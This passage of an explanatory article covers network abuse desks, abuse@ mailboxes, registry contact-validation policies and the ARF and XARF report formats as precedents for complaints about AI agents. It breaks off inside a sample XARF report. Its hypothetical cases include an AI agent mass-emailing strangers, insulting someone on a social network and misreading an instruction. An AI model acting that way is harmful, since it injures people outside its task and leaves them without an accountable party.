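# Network abuse desks and abuse report formats as precedents for complaints about AI agents

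## What an abuse desk does, and who is who when an AI agent causes harm

An abuse desk is the staff and systems at an Internet company that receive complaints about what the company's customers do online. Such a company, called a "provider" here, may connect people to the Internet, rent out servers or send mail for businesses. Typical complaints are about spam, phishing pages (fake login pages that steal passwords) or attacks on servers.

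Someone harmed over the Internet rarely knows who did it, but they can usually find out whose network the message or attack came from. The company that runs the network has an account and probably a payment record for the culprit, and it can disconnect them. So the victim complains to that company, even though they have no contract with it and have often never heard of it. The Messaging, Malware and Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group (M3AAWG, formerly MAAWG) is an industry association of Internet, hosting and mail companies that has worked against online abuse since 2004. In MAAWG's *Abuse Desk Common Practices* (2007), members remarked that the abuse desk is one of the few parts of a company that deal with outsiders.

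An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions, such as sending mail or running code, with little supervision. When an agent pesters a stranger or wrecks their files, the victim again sees the harm but has trouble finding who is responsible. Network companies have handled complaints about strangers for about thirty years. How much of their system would work for complaints about agents, and how much depends on features of the Internet that agents lack?

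### One spam complaint from start to finish

Suppose Ana gets an email advertising pills. The From line shows a florist's address, orders@florist.example. The part after the @ sign is a domain, a readable name that its owner registers and points to particular servers.

If Ana writes back to complain, she will probably reach the wrong person, because the sender fills in the From line and much spam carries somebody else's address. MAAWG's members used the word "backscatter" for the bounces that go to the innocent owner of a forged address when spam is sent to dead mailboxes. Sometimes there are so many bounces that they look like spam themselves.

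The better evidence is in the header, a block of technical lines that travels with every message and that mail programs normally hide. In Gmail, according to Google's *Trace an email with its full header*, Ana opens the message, clicks "More" and then "Show original". The lines she needs begin with the word "Received". Bernstein, who wrote the mail server qmail, explains that each server adds such a line to the top of an incoming message, and that its most important content is the IP address of the computer that handed the message over. An IP address is the number that identifies a connection to the Internet; every packet of data needs one for its origin and one for its destination. The top line in Ana's message might look like this (the names and the number are dummies reserved for examples):

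`Received: from mail.florist.example (203.0.113.25) by mx.anas-mail.example; 4 May 2026 14:57:55`

The name after "from" may be false, since a sending computer can introduce itself as it likes. The number is what Ana's own mail company saw when the computer connected. Servers have no choice about adding a "Received" line: the mail standard has the words "MUST insert", as a participant in the IETF's *what's not a trace field* discussion pointed out. (The IETF, or Internet Engineering Task Force, writes the Internet's technical standards.)

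The University of Rochester is nearly right when it tells its users that email is easy to forge but that every message carries the true IP address of the sending computer. Ana can trust the "Received" line that her own mail company added, but a spammer can write false ones below it, and the true address may belong to a machine that the spammer has broken into. Faking the address itself is hard for mail, because the two computers have to exchange several messages and the replies would go to the faked address. It is easier in a one-way flood of traffic. Daniel Karrenberg, commenting on an article by Dall'Ara, in *RIPE NCC Anti-Abuse Support*, warns that the apparent source of such an attack may be the victim.

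Ana now has a number, and a number leads to a company because of how organisations hand addresses out. Housley, Curran and colleagues (2013), in *The Internet Numbers Registry System*, describe the chain. At the top is a coordinating role known as IANA, which serves five regional registries; each registry allocates addresses to providers in its part of the world, and the providers supply their customers. Two parties must never hold the same address, so the registries have to keep accurate records of who holds which, and they publish those records. (The description by Housley and colleagues is itself an RFC, or Request for Comments, one of a series that has carried Internet standards and other technical documents since 1969, though, as the RFC Editor's *What Is an RFC?* stresses, not every RFC is a standard.)

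To complain about spam, Ana types 203.0.113.25 into a registry's lookup page and gets the name of a hosting company and its abuse contact, the published address for complaints. This address belongs to "an ISP or other network operator - not the abuser!", according to *How to Find Abuse Contact Information* from the RIPE NCC, the registry for Europe, the Middle East and parts of Asia. (An ISP is an Internet service provider.) A provider may also have a customer whose machine has its own longer name, such as shell1.company.com. *Mailbox Names for Common Services, Roles and Functions* (Crocker, 1997) requires that abuse@company.com, at the provider's own domain, work for complaints about that machine.

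Complaining to the registry would not help her. ARIN's *Spam & Network Abuse Reporting* responds to the many people who think the North American registry can stop a spammer. ARIN keeps the records but does not police how holders use their addresses. *Spam, Hacking, and Network Abuse*, from the African registry AFRINIC, says that providers are responsible for activity from their addresses and that complaints should go to them. Software makes the same mistake as people. The RIPE NCC's own abuse contact is on the parent record for all its address ranges, so Dall'Ara's colleagues receive many automatic reports that treat the registry as the attacker.

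Ana writes to the hosting company. A useful report gives the IP address and the exact time, because providers move addresses between customers and the company has to know who held this one at 14:57. The hosting company netcup also asks for logs and other evidence, and for a separate report on each incident. For spam, the desk usually needs the email's full header. MAAWG's members found that relatively few Internet users know this or know how to supply one, and most members thought a "Report as Spam" button would do more good than teaching people.

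Ana's report differs from a request for customer support. "Abuse reporters don't want help," wrote a participant in a discussion at RIPE (2022), the forum of network operators in the RIPE NCC's region. The participant explained that reporters expect network operators to want abuse off their own systems, and supply the information needed to remove it. The participant also complained of desks that reject reports from non-customers or make reporters register with a support system first.

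At the desk, a person or program checks the header, looks up which customer held the address and decides what to do. *Tickets to Hide* (Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2026) lists the choices open to a hosting company: ignore the report, notify the customer and wait, help the customer fix the problem, suspend the server, or end the contract.

The middle course is to notify the customer, and Leaseweb, another hosting company, explains its process to customers in detail. An automatic email forwards the complaint about the customer's IP address and sets a deadline. The customer must remove the content or stop the activity, mark the report as resolved, and explain what they did and how they will prevent a repeat. Customers can dispute the complaint, and Leaseweb may then ask the reporter for more data. For the most serious material, such as child sexual exploitation, Leaseweb considers objections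 only after the customer has deleted it. If the customer doesn't respond by the deadline, Leaseweb can, without further warning, discard all traffic for the address, switch off the server's network port, or suspend the account. Hetzner is a little more lenient. After its deadline passes, it sends the customer a reminder, and a staff member checks the content before the company locks the address.

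Ana may never learn the outcome of her complaint, beyond whether the mail stops. When MAAWG asked its members to name the biggest stumbling block for an abuse worker, by far the most common answer was disclosing personal information to someone with no right to it. A careful desk will therefore not tell her who the spammer was, and may not say whether it did anything.

### The parties to a network complaint

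Bijmans and colleagues, following earlier research, group the parties into three roles: the reporter, the intermediary (the provider) and the owner of the abusive resource (the customer).

Ana is the reporter in the example, but companies, researchers and automated systems also file reports. Some reporters are victims, while others act out of altruism or hope the favour will be returned. The provider has a commercial relationship with the customer but not with the reporter, which gives it a reason to be lenient with the customer.

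An abuse report seldom shows whether a customer meant to send spam or had their server broken into. The owner of a small shop, for example, may rent a server, fail to update its software, and not know that a criminal is now sending pill advertisements from it. A complaint helps such a customer because it may be the first sign of the break-in.

There are often other companies between the provider and the customer. In *Behind the Curtain*, Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2025) interviewed people at 24 hosting companies and web agencies in eleven countries. Web agencies build and maintain clients' sites on rented servers, so a client may have no dealings with the company named in the registry, and complaints have to be passed down the chain. SolidVPS, a small host, tells its customers in *My service was suspended due to an abuse claim* that it forwards complaints from its upstream provider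 and automatically suspends the service if they don't respond within 24 hours. If the customer is an agency, its client has only what remains of the 24 hours once the agency passes the complaint on.

Hosts limit the responsibility they accept for abuse. Those that Stivala and colleagues interviewed generally accepted that removing a phishing page was their job, but they regarded the website weakness that had let the criminal in as a matter for the customer or the customer's agency. Leaseweb takes a similar position. It calls itself an "unmanaged" host and tells customers that they are fully responsible for what is on their servers.

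### The parties around an AI agent

If the owner of a small business tells an AI agent to find new clients, and it emails ten thousand strangers from a rented server, Ana can complain just as she would about a human spammer. The email header contains the server's IP address, the registry lists the host for that address, and the host can warn or disconnect its customer without needing to know that software chose the recipients.

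In that case most of the parties have an obvious counterpart:

| Network complaint | Nearest match for an AI agent | What that party controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reporter | The person the agent acted on, or the platform where it acted | Evidence of what the agent did |
| Provider | The host running the agent | The server and its connection |
| Customer | The agent operator, meaning the person or organisation that sets the agent up and runs it | The agent's instructions, its passwords, and whether it keeps running |
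| Reseller | A company selling a ready-made agent built on someone else's model or servers | The operator's account |
| None | The model developer, meaning the company that trained the model | The model, and sometimes access to it |

The match is imperfect, most plainly in the bottom row. Nobody harmed by spam complains to the author of the spammer's mail program, who can neither see the messages nor stop them. A model developer is in the same position if the operator runs a downloaded copy of the model on a private machine. But many agents send each request over the Internet to the developer's own computers, so the developer can see the requests and close the account, much as a provider can. Ana cannot tell from outside which arrangement the agent uses.

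One company can also fill several rows. Someone who subscribes to a ready-made agent from a model developer may be using that developer's model, software and servers. It is then debatable whether the operator is the subscriber, who set the task, or the company, which set up nearly everything else.

If the agent insults Ana from a social network account instead of by email, she sees an account name but no IP address. The platform sees an address, but it may belong to a cloud company or a developer and be shared by thousands of other agents. The platform is therefore the first company Ana can reach, and it acts like the agent's provider because it supplies the account. Closing that account doesn't stop the agent or affect any accounts it has elsewhere. Ana may also be unable to tell from the insult that an agent wrote it.

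For an operator who meant no harm, the nearest precedent is the shopkeeper with the hijacked server, who also learns from a complaint what their own machine has been doing. The shopkeeper can find the security hole, patch it and report the repair, which is the kind of explanation Leaseweb demands. An operator whose agent misread an instruction can switch the agent off, but may be unable to explain the mistake or promise that it will not happen again.

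An IP address can be traced to a company because the registries record each holder when they hand out addresses. But anyone with a computer can start an agent without registering it, so a victim who knows only the agent's name may have nowhere to look it up.

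## The abuse@ address and whether anyone answers it

Ana found an abuse contact by looking up an IP address. An older method, which needs no lookup, is to write to abuse@ at the hosting company's domain and hope that the mailbox exists. People with complaints about AI agents often have no register to search, so an address that anyone can guess might help them too, but only if someone reads the mail.

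### What RFC 2142 asks for

Network operators were already using abuse@ when Crocker put it into a standards document, RFC 2142, in May 1997. Crocker lists fixed mailbox names for common jobs in an organisation. SALES and INFO are for business enquiries, WEBMASTER for the website and POSTMASTER for mail. The names for running a network are NOC (network operations centre) for infrastructure, SECURITY for security bulletins and queries, and ABUSE for "Inappropriate public behaviour". Crocker gives no further definition or examples of abuse.

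An organisation needs only the mailbox names that match what it does, and it needs abuse@ only at its main domain. The names are not case-sensitive. Crocker calls an automatic acknowledgement "usually helpful", but cautions against "duelling mail robots", two automatic systems that keep replying to each other. In the one-sentence security section, he warns that it will be easier to flood mailboxes with junk once more systems use the same names.

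Crocker's RFC 2142 requires that mail to a listed name reach a recipient appropriate to the role, but it doesn't require anyone to read, answer or act on a complaint. It also sets no deadline, and no penalty for a company that has no abuse@ mailbox.

The document's history explains some of this modesty. Paul Vixie, a network engineer, wrote the first draft, *Standard Electronic Mail Addresses For Internet Operations* (1996), mainly to collect names that people were already using. He gave abuse@ and trouble@ as examples that had caught on without any standard. The draft also listed optional names, including ROUTING, HELP and ROOT.

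RFC 2142 omits those optional names. In *RFC for well-known admin email addresses?*, Crocker (1997) told the North American Network Operators' Group (NANOG) mailing list that the document had sat in a queue for about eight months and that the final version left out some addresses "which aren't known to be heavily supported already". So abuse@ presumably survived because enough companies already had it, and RFC 2142 was mostly a record of existing practice.

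Vixie (1997) replied the same day, in *RFC for well-known admin email addresses?*, that the draft had become a "political cesspool", with people pulling it in every direction, and that he had abandoned it. He had also objected to being mentioned in the acknowledgements and believed that Crocker had removed the mention. The published text still credits Vixie's draft.

### How many of these mailboxes exist

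The European Commission paid for a study of how criminals misuse the domain name system, which turns names such as florist.example into IP addresses. For its technical report, *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse*, Bayer, Nosyk and colleagues (2022) tested five of Crocker's mailbox names (abuse, security, noc, hostmaster and webmaster) on samples totalling about 2.6 million domains and on a list of the million most popular domains.

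They did this without sending any mail. Before one server passes a message to another, it names the recipient, and the receiving server accepts or refuses. The scanner stopped after that step. Some servers accept any name, so the scanner also tried a random one, and the researchers put domains whose servers accepted both in a separate category. The table leaves out .net, where the results were close to those for .com.

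| Result of the scan | .com | Country endings such as .de | New endings such as .shop | Million most popular domains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domain lists no mail server | 35.5% | 18.4% | 61.6% | 21.5% |
| Connection failed | 25.6% | 19.1% | 9.7% | 13.0% |
| Server accepts any name | 12.3% | 18.9% | 7.7% | 20.4% |
| None of the five names works | 17.6% | 30.9% | 17.0% | 21.0% |
| At least one of the five works | 9.0% | 12.7% | 4.0% | 24.2% |

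The bottom row is a lower bound, since some of the domains that accept any name may well have a real abuse@ mailbox, and a failed connection doesn't show whether a mailbox exists. Among domains that gave a clear yes or no, at least one name worked for about a third of .com domains and a little over half of the popular ones. More popular domains were considerably more likely to have a working name, with a lower bound of 43.9% for the thousand most popular. Abuse@ was the most common of the five names and worked at about 68% of the domains where any did.

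These figures are less useful to Ana than they seem, because most of the domains belong to people like the florist, who have a website but no abuse desk. Bayer and colleagues wanted to warn those people that criminals had broken into their sites. Since European data protection law took effect in 2018, registration records have mostly hidden owners' email addresses, so guessing a mailbox name is one of the few ways left to reach them. Ana needs to reach the hosting company, and a survey of all domains provides little evidence of whether hosting companies have working abuse@ mailboxes.

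*Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (Maass, Clement and Hollick, 2021) reviews earlier campaigns that emailed warnings to website owners. It reports that in two of them, more than half of the messages to standard addresses such as abuse@ bounced. Messages to addresses from public registration records bounced less often, though the rate was still above 10% in several studies and only 3% in one.

For their own campaign, Maass and colleagues looked up German website operators' contact details by hand on the operators' sites, and only 10 of 555 emails bounced. An email that doesn't bounce may still land in a spam folder. Only 150 recipients gave any sign of having read the email, by replying or opening a link in it, and the other 395 emails neither bounced nor got a reaction.

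### Attempts to make companies keep the address working

The standard set no penalty, so volunteers created one. The website rfc-ignorant.org published lists of domains that broke the mail standards, including one for domains without a working abuse@ mailbox and another for postmaster@. Mail administrators could set their servers to check these lists and distrust or refuse mail from the listed domains, as they did with blocklists of spammers. The site closed in 2012. Anyone can show that an address bounces by sending a test message, but people outside a company can't so easily show that its staff delete complaints unread.

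The regional registries have more power over providers, which depend on them for IP addresses. Their records are also organized by IP address rather than domain, so they list the contact Ana used. APNIC, the registry for the Asia-Pacific region, made a contact for incident reports mandatory in 2010. The RIPE community, which sets policy for the RIPE NCC, made an abuse contact mandatory in 2012. At first RIPE did not require anyone to check that the contact worked, and the RIPE NCC was receiving several hundred reports of invalid contact details a year.

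RIPE (2017) then adopted a policy under which the RIPE NCC tests every abuse contact at least once a year. In a preliminary test of a random batch, 10% to 25% looked wrong or inactive. For the yearly test, software checks the format of the address and the settings of its domain, then queries the mail server to see whether the mailbox exists, much as Bayer's scanner did. It sends no email and doesn't notify providers whose addresses pass. When an address fails, the RIPE NCC sends a link for the holder to click and, if necessary, follows up with the member responsible. It can ultimately close a member's account and take back IP addresses, though it promised to be "sympathetic" to members with a temporary problem.

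A smaller share of addresses failed in the first full round than the preliminary test had suggested. Fokaeos (2019), in *Policy Proposal Implemented*, announced that about 5,500 of some 77,000 had failed, or 7%. Many dead contacts seem to be accidents. The German government's computer emergency team found more than 40 in three months among German holders of IP addresses alone, and most of its messages came back with "user unknown". Hungenberg (2018), in *Decision on Proposal 2017-02*, wrote that most of these holders had not been trying to avoid reports. Technical faults, for example, had broken some of the addresses. A yearly check is well suited to such faults.

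APNIC chose a harder test, proposed in Palet Martínez and Siddiqui (2018), *Validation of "abuse-mailbox" and other IRT emails*, which requires a person to respond every six months. In their example procedure, APNIC sends the mailbox two emails, one with a web address and one with a code. Someone has to open the page, enter the code, solve a CAPTCHA, and tick a box to confirm that staff monitor the mailbox and that reports get a response. Palet Martínez and Siddiqui also wanted to ban compulsory web forms. Companies that report abuse usually do it automatically, and forms would force them to write new software for every provider, which puts the cost on the victims. They argued that the provider should pay instead, since it earns money from the customer who caused the trouble.

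APNIC put a simpler version into force in mid-2019, with a link to click and a confirmation page. If nobody confirms within 15 days, APNIC marks the contact as invalid in the public record. After 30 days it restricts the member's access to MyAPNIC, the website where members manage their addresses. After the first months, Odagi (2020) reported in *prop-125* that members had confirmed 5,995 of 9,623 requests (62.3%). By September, in Odagi's second *prop-125* update (2020), the rate was 88.4%. It rose because APNIC sent fewer requests in the later period (6,762), while the number of confirmations hardly changed (5,978). APNIC had also suspended the restriction on MyAPNIC while it fixed software bugs, so the figures don't show how members respond to the full penalty.

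An unconfirmed request also doesn't prove that a mailbox is dead. Some members read APNIC's emails but distrusted them, because abuse desks deal with phishing every day and these unexpected emails asked them to click a link to confirm an address. A government department told APNIC that its staff had instructions not to click on such links. A large provider explained that its abuse address went to a team of more than 100 people, whose procedures didn't cover such messages. A university complained that the tests were themselves a form of spam and wasted time its staff needed for real complaints. APNIC's staff suggested testing once a year and finding an alternative to emailed links.

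Palet Martínez proposed a similar test to RIPE, where it failed. The first version would have required providers to confirm that they monitored the mailbox and responded to reports. Under the final version, the RIPE NCC would only have emailed every abuse contact twice a year to check that the message arrived, and providers could not have forced reporters to use a form. Even for this, the RIPE NCC's analysis for RIPE (2019) estimated that it would open about 64,000 cases a year, compared with some 6,000 in 2019, and need around ten times the staff for the work.

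The debate lasted more than a year. Palet Martínez (2020), in a reply titled *Report & Co-Chair's Decision on Proposal 2019-04*, quoted the working group chairs' summary of it. Serge Droz, who supported the proposal, thought that a company unable to answer one email every six months probably had deeper problems, and that a working test would stop companies from claiming they never received a report. Nick Hilliard replied that it wasn't the registry's job to tell members how to handle complaints, and saw no compelling reason to expect the test to reduce abuse. Gert Doering argued that the test would not make people handle reports if they didn't want to, and that the existing check already caught honest mistakes. The chairs withdrew the proposal in September 2020 for lack of consensus, and an appeal by Palet Martínez failed the following month.

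### Passing the test without reading the mail

Doering's point is hard to answer. Palet Martínez and Siddiqui themselves worried about mailboxes whose owners reply only to APNIC's test emails. They proposed that APNIC sometimes send its tests from unfamiliar domains with different wording, and open an address where ignored reporters could complain. APNIC opened that address. *Validation of POCs Referenced as Abuse Contacts*, a draft policy Hopkins circulated in North America, raised the same worry about mailboxes that respond only to ARIN, but ARIN's community later abandoned it. The RIPE NCC only checks the mailbox. When a reporter complains that a provider ignored a report, it replies that it has no mandate to interfere in how members handle abuse.

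Operators disagree about how badly abuse contacts work. In April 2026 Weitong Li, a researcher at Virginia Tech, asked NANOG's members to fill in a survey about them (Li 2026, *Survey on IP Address Abuse Reporting Practices and Managements*). In response, Randy Bush, a veteran operator, posted the public record for one of his address ranges, which lists blackhole@bogus.com as the abuse contact. The range has "legacy" status, and RIPE's yearly check skips contacts that appear only on such ranges. Another participant's reply supported Crocker's sentence about flooding. It described abuse mailboxes filling up with automatic complaints from people who saw something odd in their home router's log, until the company ignores the mailbox or checks it half-heartedly. One persistent reporter had copied this participant in on more than a million spam complaints to a former employer.

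Bush, by contrast, wrote that his research network gets a message or two a month, "and we respond". Both accounts may be accurate, since a consumer Internet provider and a small research network attract very different mail. Li's team is running a controlled experiment with several thousand reports, which should provide better evidence than either anecdote of whether reports that arrive lead to any cleanup.

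One sceptic told Li to skip the survey, look up 100 random IP addresses and see how many had anything close to a useful contact. Four months later Ipregistry, a company that sells data about IP addresses, did roughly this for the Asia-Pacific region. Its *The Abuse Contact for an IP Address Is Often Nobody's Job* (2026) reports that 235 of 260 addresses (90.4%) had an abuse contact. But for 90 of the 260, the contact was a national registry, such as the one for Korea or Japan. Those mailboxes work, but the people who read them can't disconnect anyone's customer. Ipregistry drew its sample in proportion to the size of address blocks, so China, Japan and Korea account for most of it, and these proportions could be quite different for a typical provider.

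The same problem arises when a provider hands some of its addresses to another company. *Operational Accountability for Abuse Contacts in Sub-Allocated Address Space*, proposed in August 2026 by Yu and Kwan, two members of APNIC's community, would require whoever hands on the addresses to make sure that reports reach someone who can act on them, so that contacts are "operationally meaningful, not merely reachable". APNIC's staff replied that they didn't know how they would test for a "reliable operational path", and that checking forwarding arrangements could be a lot of work. They also noted that under the current policy, the company that hands on the addresses isn't responsible for what happens to a report after it arrives. The proposal did not reach consensus at the September meeting and went back to the mailing list (APNIC, 2026).

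Unlike RFC 2142, APNIC's rules require members to respond promptly to abuse reports, but they don't spell out the consequence of failing to do so. Kwan (2026), in *Align implementation of Prop-125 in APNIC Policy (APNIC-127)*, proposes making persistent failure to monitor the mailbox or respond to reports a breach of policy. APNIC would start with a written notice, then mark the contact as invalid, then limit access to MyAPNIC, and in stubborn cases could take back the member's IP addresses. Providers could process reports with software, as long as they didn't systematically ignore legitimate ones. Kwan concedes that APNIC could hardly audit any of this in advance and would have to rely mainly on complaints, so someone whose report was ignored would have to complain to APNIC.

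## The report formats ARF and XARF

An abuse desk has to work out what each message it receives is about. Ana might write three angry lines and forget the IP address. Security companies might each send thousands of reports a day in their own layouts, so a desk that wants software to sort them needs a separate program for each layout. Two formats are meant to remove that work. ARF, the Abuse Reporting Format, is for complaints about email. XARF, the eXtended Abuse Reporting Format, is for those and most other kinds of network abuse.

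ARF, the older of the two, is an IETF standard, RFC 5965. Shafranovich, Levine and Kucherawy (2010) explain in *An Extensible Format for Email Feedback Reports* that they wrote it because mail operators were exchanging more and more abuse reports, but each had invented its own format, and recipients had to write custom software to read them. Earlier attempts at a common format had failed, and they hoped that theirs would "have a better fate".

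### An ARF report, line by line

An ARF report is itself an email. It uses MIME, the system that lets ordinary emails carry attachments, to hold three parts: a text for people, a block of fields for software, and the message that someone is complaining about. Suppose Ana clicks "Report spam" on the pill advertisement, and her mail company passes the complaint to the company that hosts the spammer's server. The report might look like this (the names and numbers are dummies again):

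```
From: reports@anas-mail.example
To: abuse@host.example
Date: Mon, 4 May 2026 15:20:00 +0000
Subject: FW: Cheap pills
MIME-Version: 1.0
Content-Type: multipart/report; report-type=feedback-report;
    boundary="cut-here"

--cut-here
Content-Type: text/plain

One of our users reported this message as spam. We received
it from 203.0.113.25 on 4 May 2026 at 14:57:55 UTC.

--cut-here
Content-Type: message/feedback-report

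Feedback-Type: abuse
User-Agent: AnasMailReporter/2.1
Version: 1
Source-IP: 203.0.113.25
Arrival-Date: Mon, 4 May 2026 14:57:55 +0000
Original-Mail-From: <orders@florist.example>
Original-Rcpt-To: <ana@anas-mail.example>

--cut-here
Content-Type: message/rfc822

Received: from mail.florist.example (203.0.113.25)
    by mx.anas-mail.example; Mon, 4 May 2026 14:57:55 +0000
From: orders@florist.example
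To: ana@anas-mail.example
Subject: Cheap pills

Buy our pills today.

--cut-here--
```

The lines above the first "cut-here" are an ordinary email header. Ana's mail company sends the report to the host's abuse@ mailbox. The subject line is the spam's, with "FW:" added in front. The standard permits no other change, because many small operators read reports in a normal mail program and rely on the subject line to process them. "Multipart/report" marks the email as an administrative message, such as a bounce, and "report-type=feedback-report" marks it as ARF. The "boundary" setting gives the string that separates the parts of the email.

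The text part tells whoever opens the email what happened. Software should not use it if it conflicts with the rest of the report.

The field part opens with the three fields that every report must contain. Only Feedback-Type describes the complaint, by giving its kind, such as "abuse" for spam or some other misuse of email. User-Agent names the program that produced the report, for documentation and debugging. Receivers should not draw conclusions from it, since anyone can forge it. Version gives the format version, which is 1.

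The four optional fields below them are more useful to the host. The host needs Source-IP and Arrival-Date to find out which customer held the address at the time. Original-Mail-From is the sender's address that the spammer's computer gave while delivering the message, which can differ from the From line that Ana sees. Original-Rcpt-To is the recipient's address. Other optional fields can hold a web address found in the spam, a domain that the reporter considers relevant, or the results of checks on whether the sender's address was genuine. The standard doesn't specify how to choose the relevant domain, and it includes a reminder that receivers can't be sure how the reporter chose it.

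The last part is the spam itself. "Message/rfc822" is MIME's name for a complete email, and this one starts with the "Received" line that Ana's mail company added. The reporter may leave out the body but must send the header. Shafranovich and colleagues recommend sending the whole message unaltered, because changes can hinder an investigation.

If the parts of a report disagree, the host should trust the original message over the fields, which are only the reporter's assertions about the message. If a bug in the reporting program wrote 203.0.113.52 after Source-IP, for example, the host should go by the 203.0.113.25 in the "Received" line. The rule protects against careless reporters more than dishonest ones, because someone who wants to frame the florist can invent the whole message. The standard's security section warns that the copy of the message may be as false as the rest of the report.

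Each report covers one message. If fifty of Ana's neighbours click the same button, the host gets fifty reports, although a reporter can use a field called Incidents to state that one report stands for several similar events. The standard does not cover summaries. A desk therefore gets a great deal of mail, but it can check the evidence for each complaint separately.

Email suits this design unusually well because the victim has a complete copy of the offending message, and a mail provider the victim trusts has already recorded the sender's IP address in it.

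### Adding to ARF without breaking it

The rules for changing ARF allow for old and new programs running side by side, because mail companies won't all update their software on the same day. Any new field must be optional, and receiving software must ignore fields that it doesn't support. Adding a required field would need a new version of the standard. The longer of the two sample reports in RFC 5965 contains a field, Removal-Recipient, that the standard doesn't define, and a program that follows the rules would ignore it.

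IANA, which oversees the allocation of IP addresses, also keeps the public list of ARF's fields and complaint types. Anyone can add to it by publishing a specification, and two named experts review the additions. Organisations can use unregistered experimental fields, but only with others that have explicitly agreed to it.

IANA's *Messaging Abuse Reporting Format (MARF) Parameters* (2010, last updated May 2026) lists 25 ARF fields, up from 13 in 2010. Eleven of the twelve additions are only for automatic reports about messages that failed an authentication check, which tests whether the sender was entitled to use the domain in the address. The twelfth, Source-Port, applies to any complaint. A port is a number that distinguishes connections at the same IP address, so it helps a provider that has put many customers behind one address tell them apart.

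The complaint types have changed even less. RFC 5965 began with "abuse", "fraud", "virus" and "other", and IANA has since added "auth-failure" for failed authentication checks and "not-spam" for correcting a message wrongly marked as spam. Falk and Kucherawy (2012), in *Creation and Use of Email Feedback Reports*, found only "abuse" and "auth-failure" in wide enough use to give advice about. They warn that a mailbox provider may label everything "abuse", and that a reporter who chooses a more exact type can't assume the receiver will treat it differently. Because ARF allows unfamiliar content, a reporter never knows which optional fields anybody reads.

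### Where to send a report and whom to believe

RFC 5965 defines the layout of a report. It does not specify where to send one, how to check its contents, or how reporters and receivers come to trust each other. Shafranovich and colleagues assumed that good practice would develop and that later documents would record it.

These gaps matter most to a desk that wants to act automatically. If a host's software suspended any server after five reports, a rival of the florist could send five invented ones and take the shop offline. Shafranovich and colleagues suggest checking where a report came from before any automatic action. The usual methods are SPF, in which a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail, and DKIM, in which those servers add a digital signature. Both show which domain the report came from, but not whether the complaint is true. Attackers can also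 exploit honest reporters. Some systems report every message that reaches a trap address, which no real person uses, and an attacker who discovers one can mail it repeatedly to flood an abuse desk with genuine-looking reports.

Falk and Kucherawy's RFC 6650 provided some of the missing practical guidance two years later. It distinguishes reports the receiver has asked for from unsolicited ones. Most ARF reports are solicited, sent under a private agreement between two mail systems to exchange complaints, which usually start when someone clicks a spam button. This agreement, called a feedback loop, settles in advance where the reports go and whether to believe them.

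Ana's mail company has no such agreement with a host it has never dealt with. In that case, Falk and Kucherawy recommend the abuse contact in the registry's record for the IP address, or abuse@ at a related domain. Reporters should not write to every network the message passed through. They should also avoid an address that belongs to the abusers, because the report could reveal who complained.

Falk and Kucherawy are strict about what deserves a report, since each one costs the receiver money. A complaint from a person justifies a report, and so does mail to a trap address. A spam filter's classification of a message as spam does not, because it gives the desk little basis for action. Reporters must also offer the receiver a way to stop the reports, although Falk and Kucherawy admit that no standard way to ask for this existed.

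A receiving desk can separate good reports from bad ones by checking the copied message for IP addresses and domains it is responsible for. It can also match similar reports to find a bulk sender. Falk and Kucherawy think a personal reply describing what the desk did may be worthwhile, partly because a reporter who hears nothing may start blocking the provider's mail. Reporters who write to strangers should therefore use an address that can receive replies.

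Their advice on layout assumes that some desks will see only the text part of a report. A reporter writing to an unfamiliar desk should therefore repeat everything important there, and a report that is hard to read as plain text may be discarded. Desks should not reject a complaint merely because it isn't in ARF, so Ana can still write an ordinary email.

A report can also expose the person who complains. If Ana subscribes to a mailing list and reports a message from it, the copy in the report may reveal her address to the receiver, even though the list had kept it hidden. RFC 6590 describes how to obscure data that identify users. Falk and Kucherawy allow mailbox providers to do this and require anyone who receives reports to accept reports altered this way. However, RFC 5965 had already noted that the receiver may need the missing details to respond.

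### From ARF to XARF

Much of what abuse desks handle involves no email, but an ARF report must have the original message attached. When a criminal guesses passwords on a company's server, for example, the victim has no message to attach. RFC 5965 also limits the format to email abuse and closely related matters.

In December 2010, Tobias Knecht of Abusix, which sells software for abuse desks, announced an extension of ARF, then spelled X-ARF, on the mailing list of RIPE's anti-abuse working group. Participants were discussing whether RIPE should publish advice on how to report abuse, and Knecht (2010), in *How to Ask For A Website to Be taken Down*, replied that a format "used by more and more people" already existed. Someone asked when it would go to the IETF to become an official standard, and Knecht answered that there was no such plan at the moment.

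Another participant, Mark Foster, objected that anything that made reporting harder for victims was counterproductive. Vesely (2010), in *How to Ask For A Website to Be taken Down*, replied that automation was supposed to make reporting easier, and pointed to the "Report as Spam" button in webmail. Both have a point, because a button helps only where somebody has built one. Ana can click one to report spam, but if someone is guessing passwords on her own server, she has to find a program that writes the report or write it by hand.

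The Python library *pyxarf* produces reports in the early format. Its sample report describes a login attack and gives the attacker's IP address, the date, the service under attack (SSH, used for remote login to servers), the port, and a sample of the evidence. The report links to a schema, a file that lists the fields this type of report must have and what each may contain. Software can check a report against the schema before sending it. In one example, the library rejects a report because the port number is text instead of an integer.

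By version 3, an XARF report was a document in JSON, a plain-text notation of names and values that nearly every programming language can read. To email one, reporters used ARF's three-part format. They kept the text part, set Feedback-Type to "xarf", and put the JSON document where the original message would go. According to the XARF project's notes on version 3, this type is unofficial and ordinary ARF software should be expected to fail on it. The type was still not on IANA's list in May 2026, and ARF's rules allow unlisted types only between organisations that have agreed beforehand to use them. Falk and Kucherawy recommend setting reports of unknown types aside for a person to handle, which is the best outcome at a desk without XARF software.

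JSON also lets people send reports by means other than email. Abusix's *Introduction* says people send XARF reports through web APIs and data streams as well as by email.

The current version of XARF is 4, a redesign with a separate schema for each type of report. In June 2026 the project archived its version 3 files and directed new users to version 4. People who still read version 3 were unaffected because the old schemas remain online, though the project will not update them. The official libraries convert version 3 reports to the new layout and add a warning.

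### An XARF report, line by line

Suppose that the server at 203.0.113.25 also tries passwords on a bakery's computer, and that a security company reports it on the bakery's behalf. A version 4 report could look like this:

```
{
  "xarf_version": "4.2.0",
  "report_id": "3f0c8a52-6d1e-4b7a-9c35-1e2f4a6b8d90",
  "timestamp": "2026-05-05T09:12:00Z",
  "reporter": {
    "org": "Example Bakery",
    "contact": "office@bakery.example",
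    "domain": "bakery.example"
  },
  "sender": {
    "org": "Example Security",
    "contact": "reports@security.example",
    "domain": "security.example"
  },
  "source_identifier": "203.0.113.25",
  "source_port": 51544,
  "category": "connection",
  "type": "login_attack",
  "first_seen": "2026-05-05T08:40:00Z",
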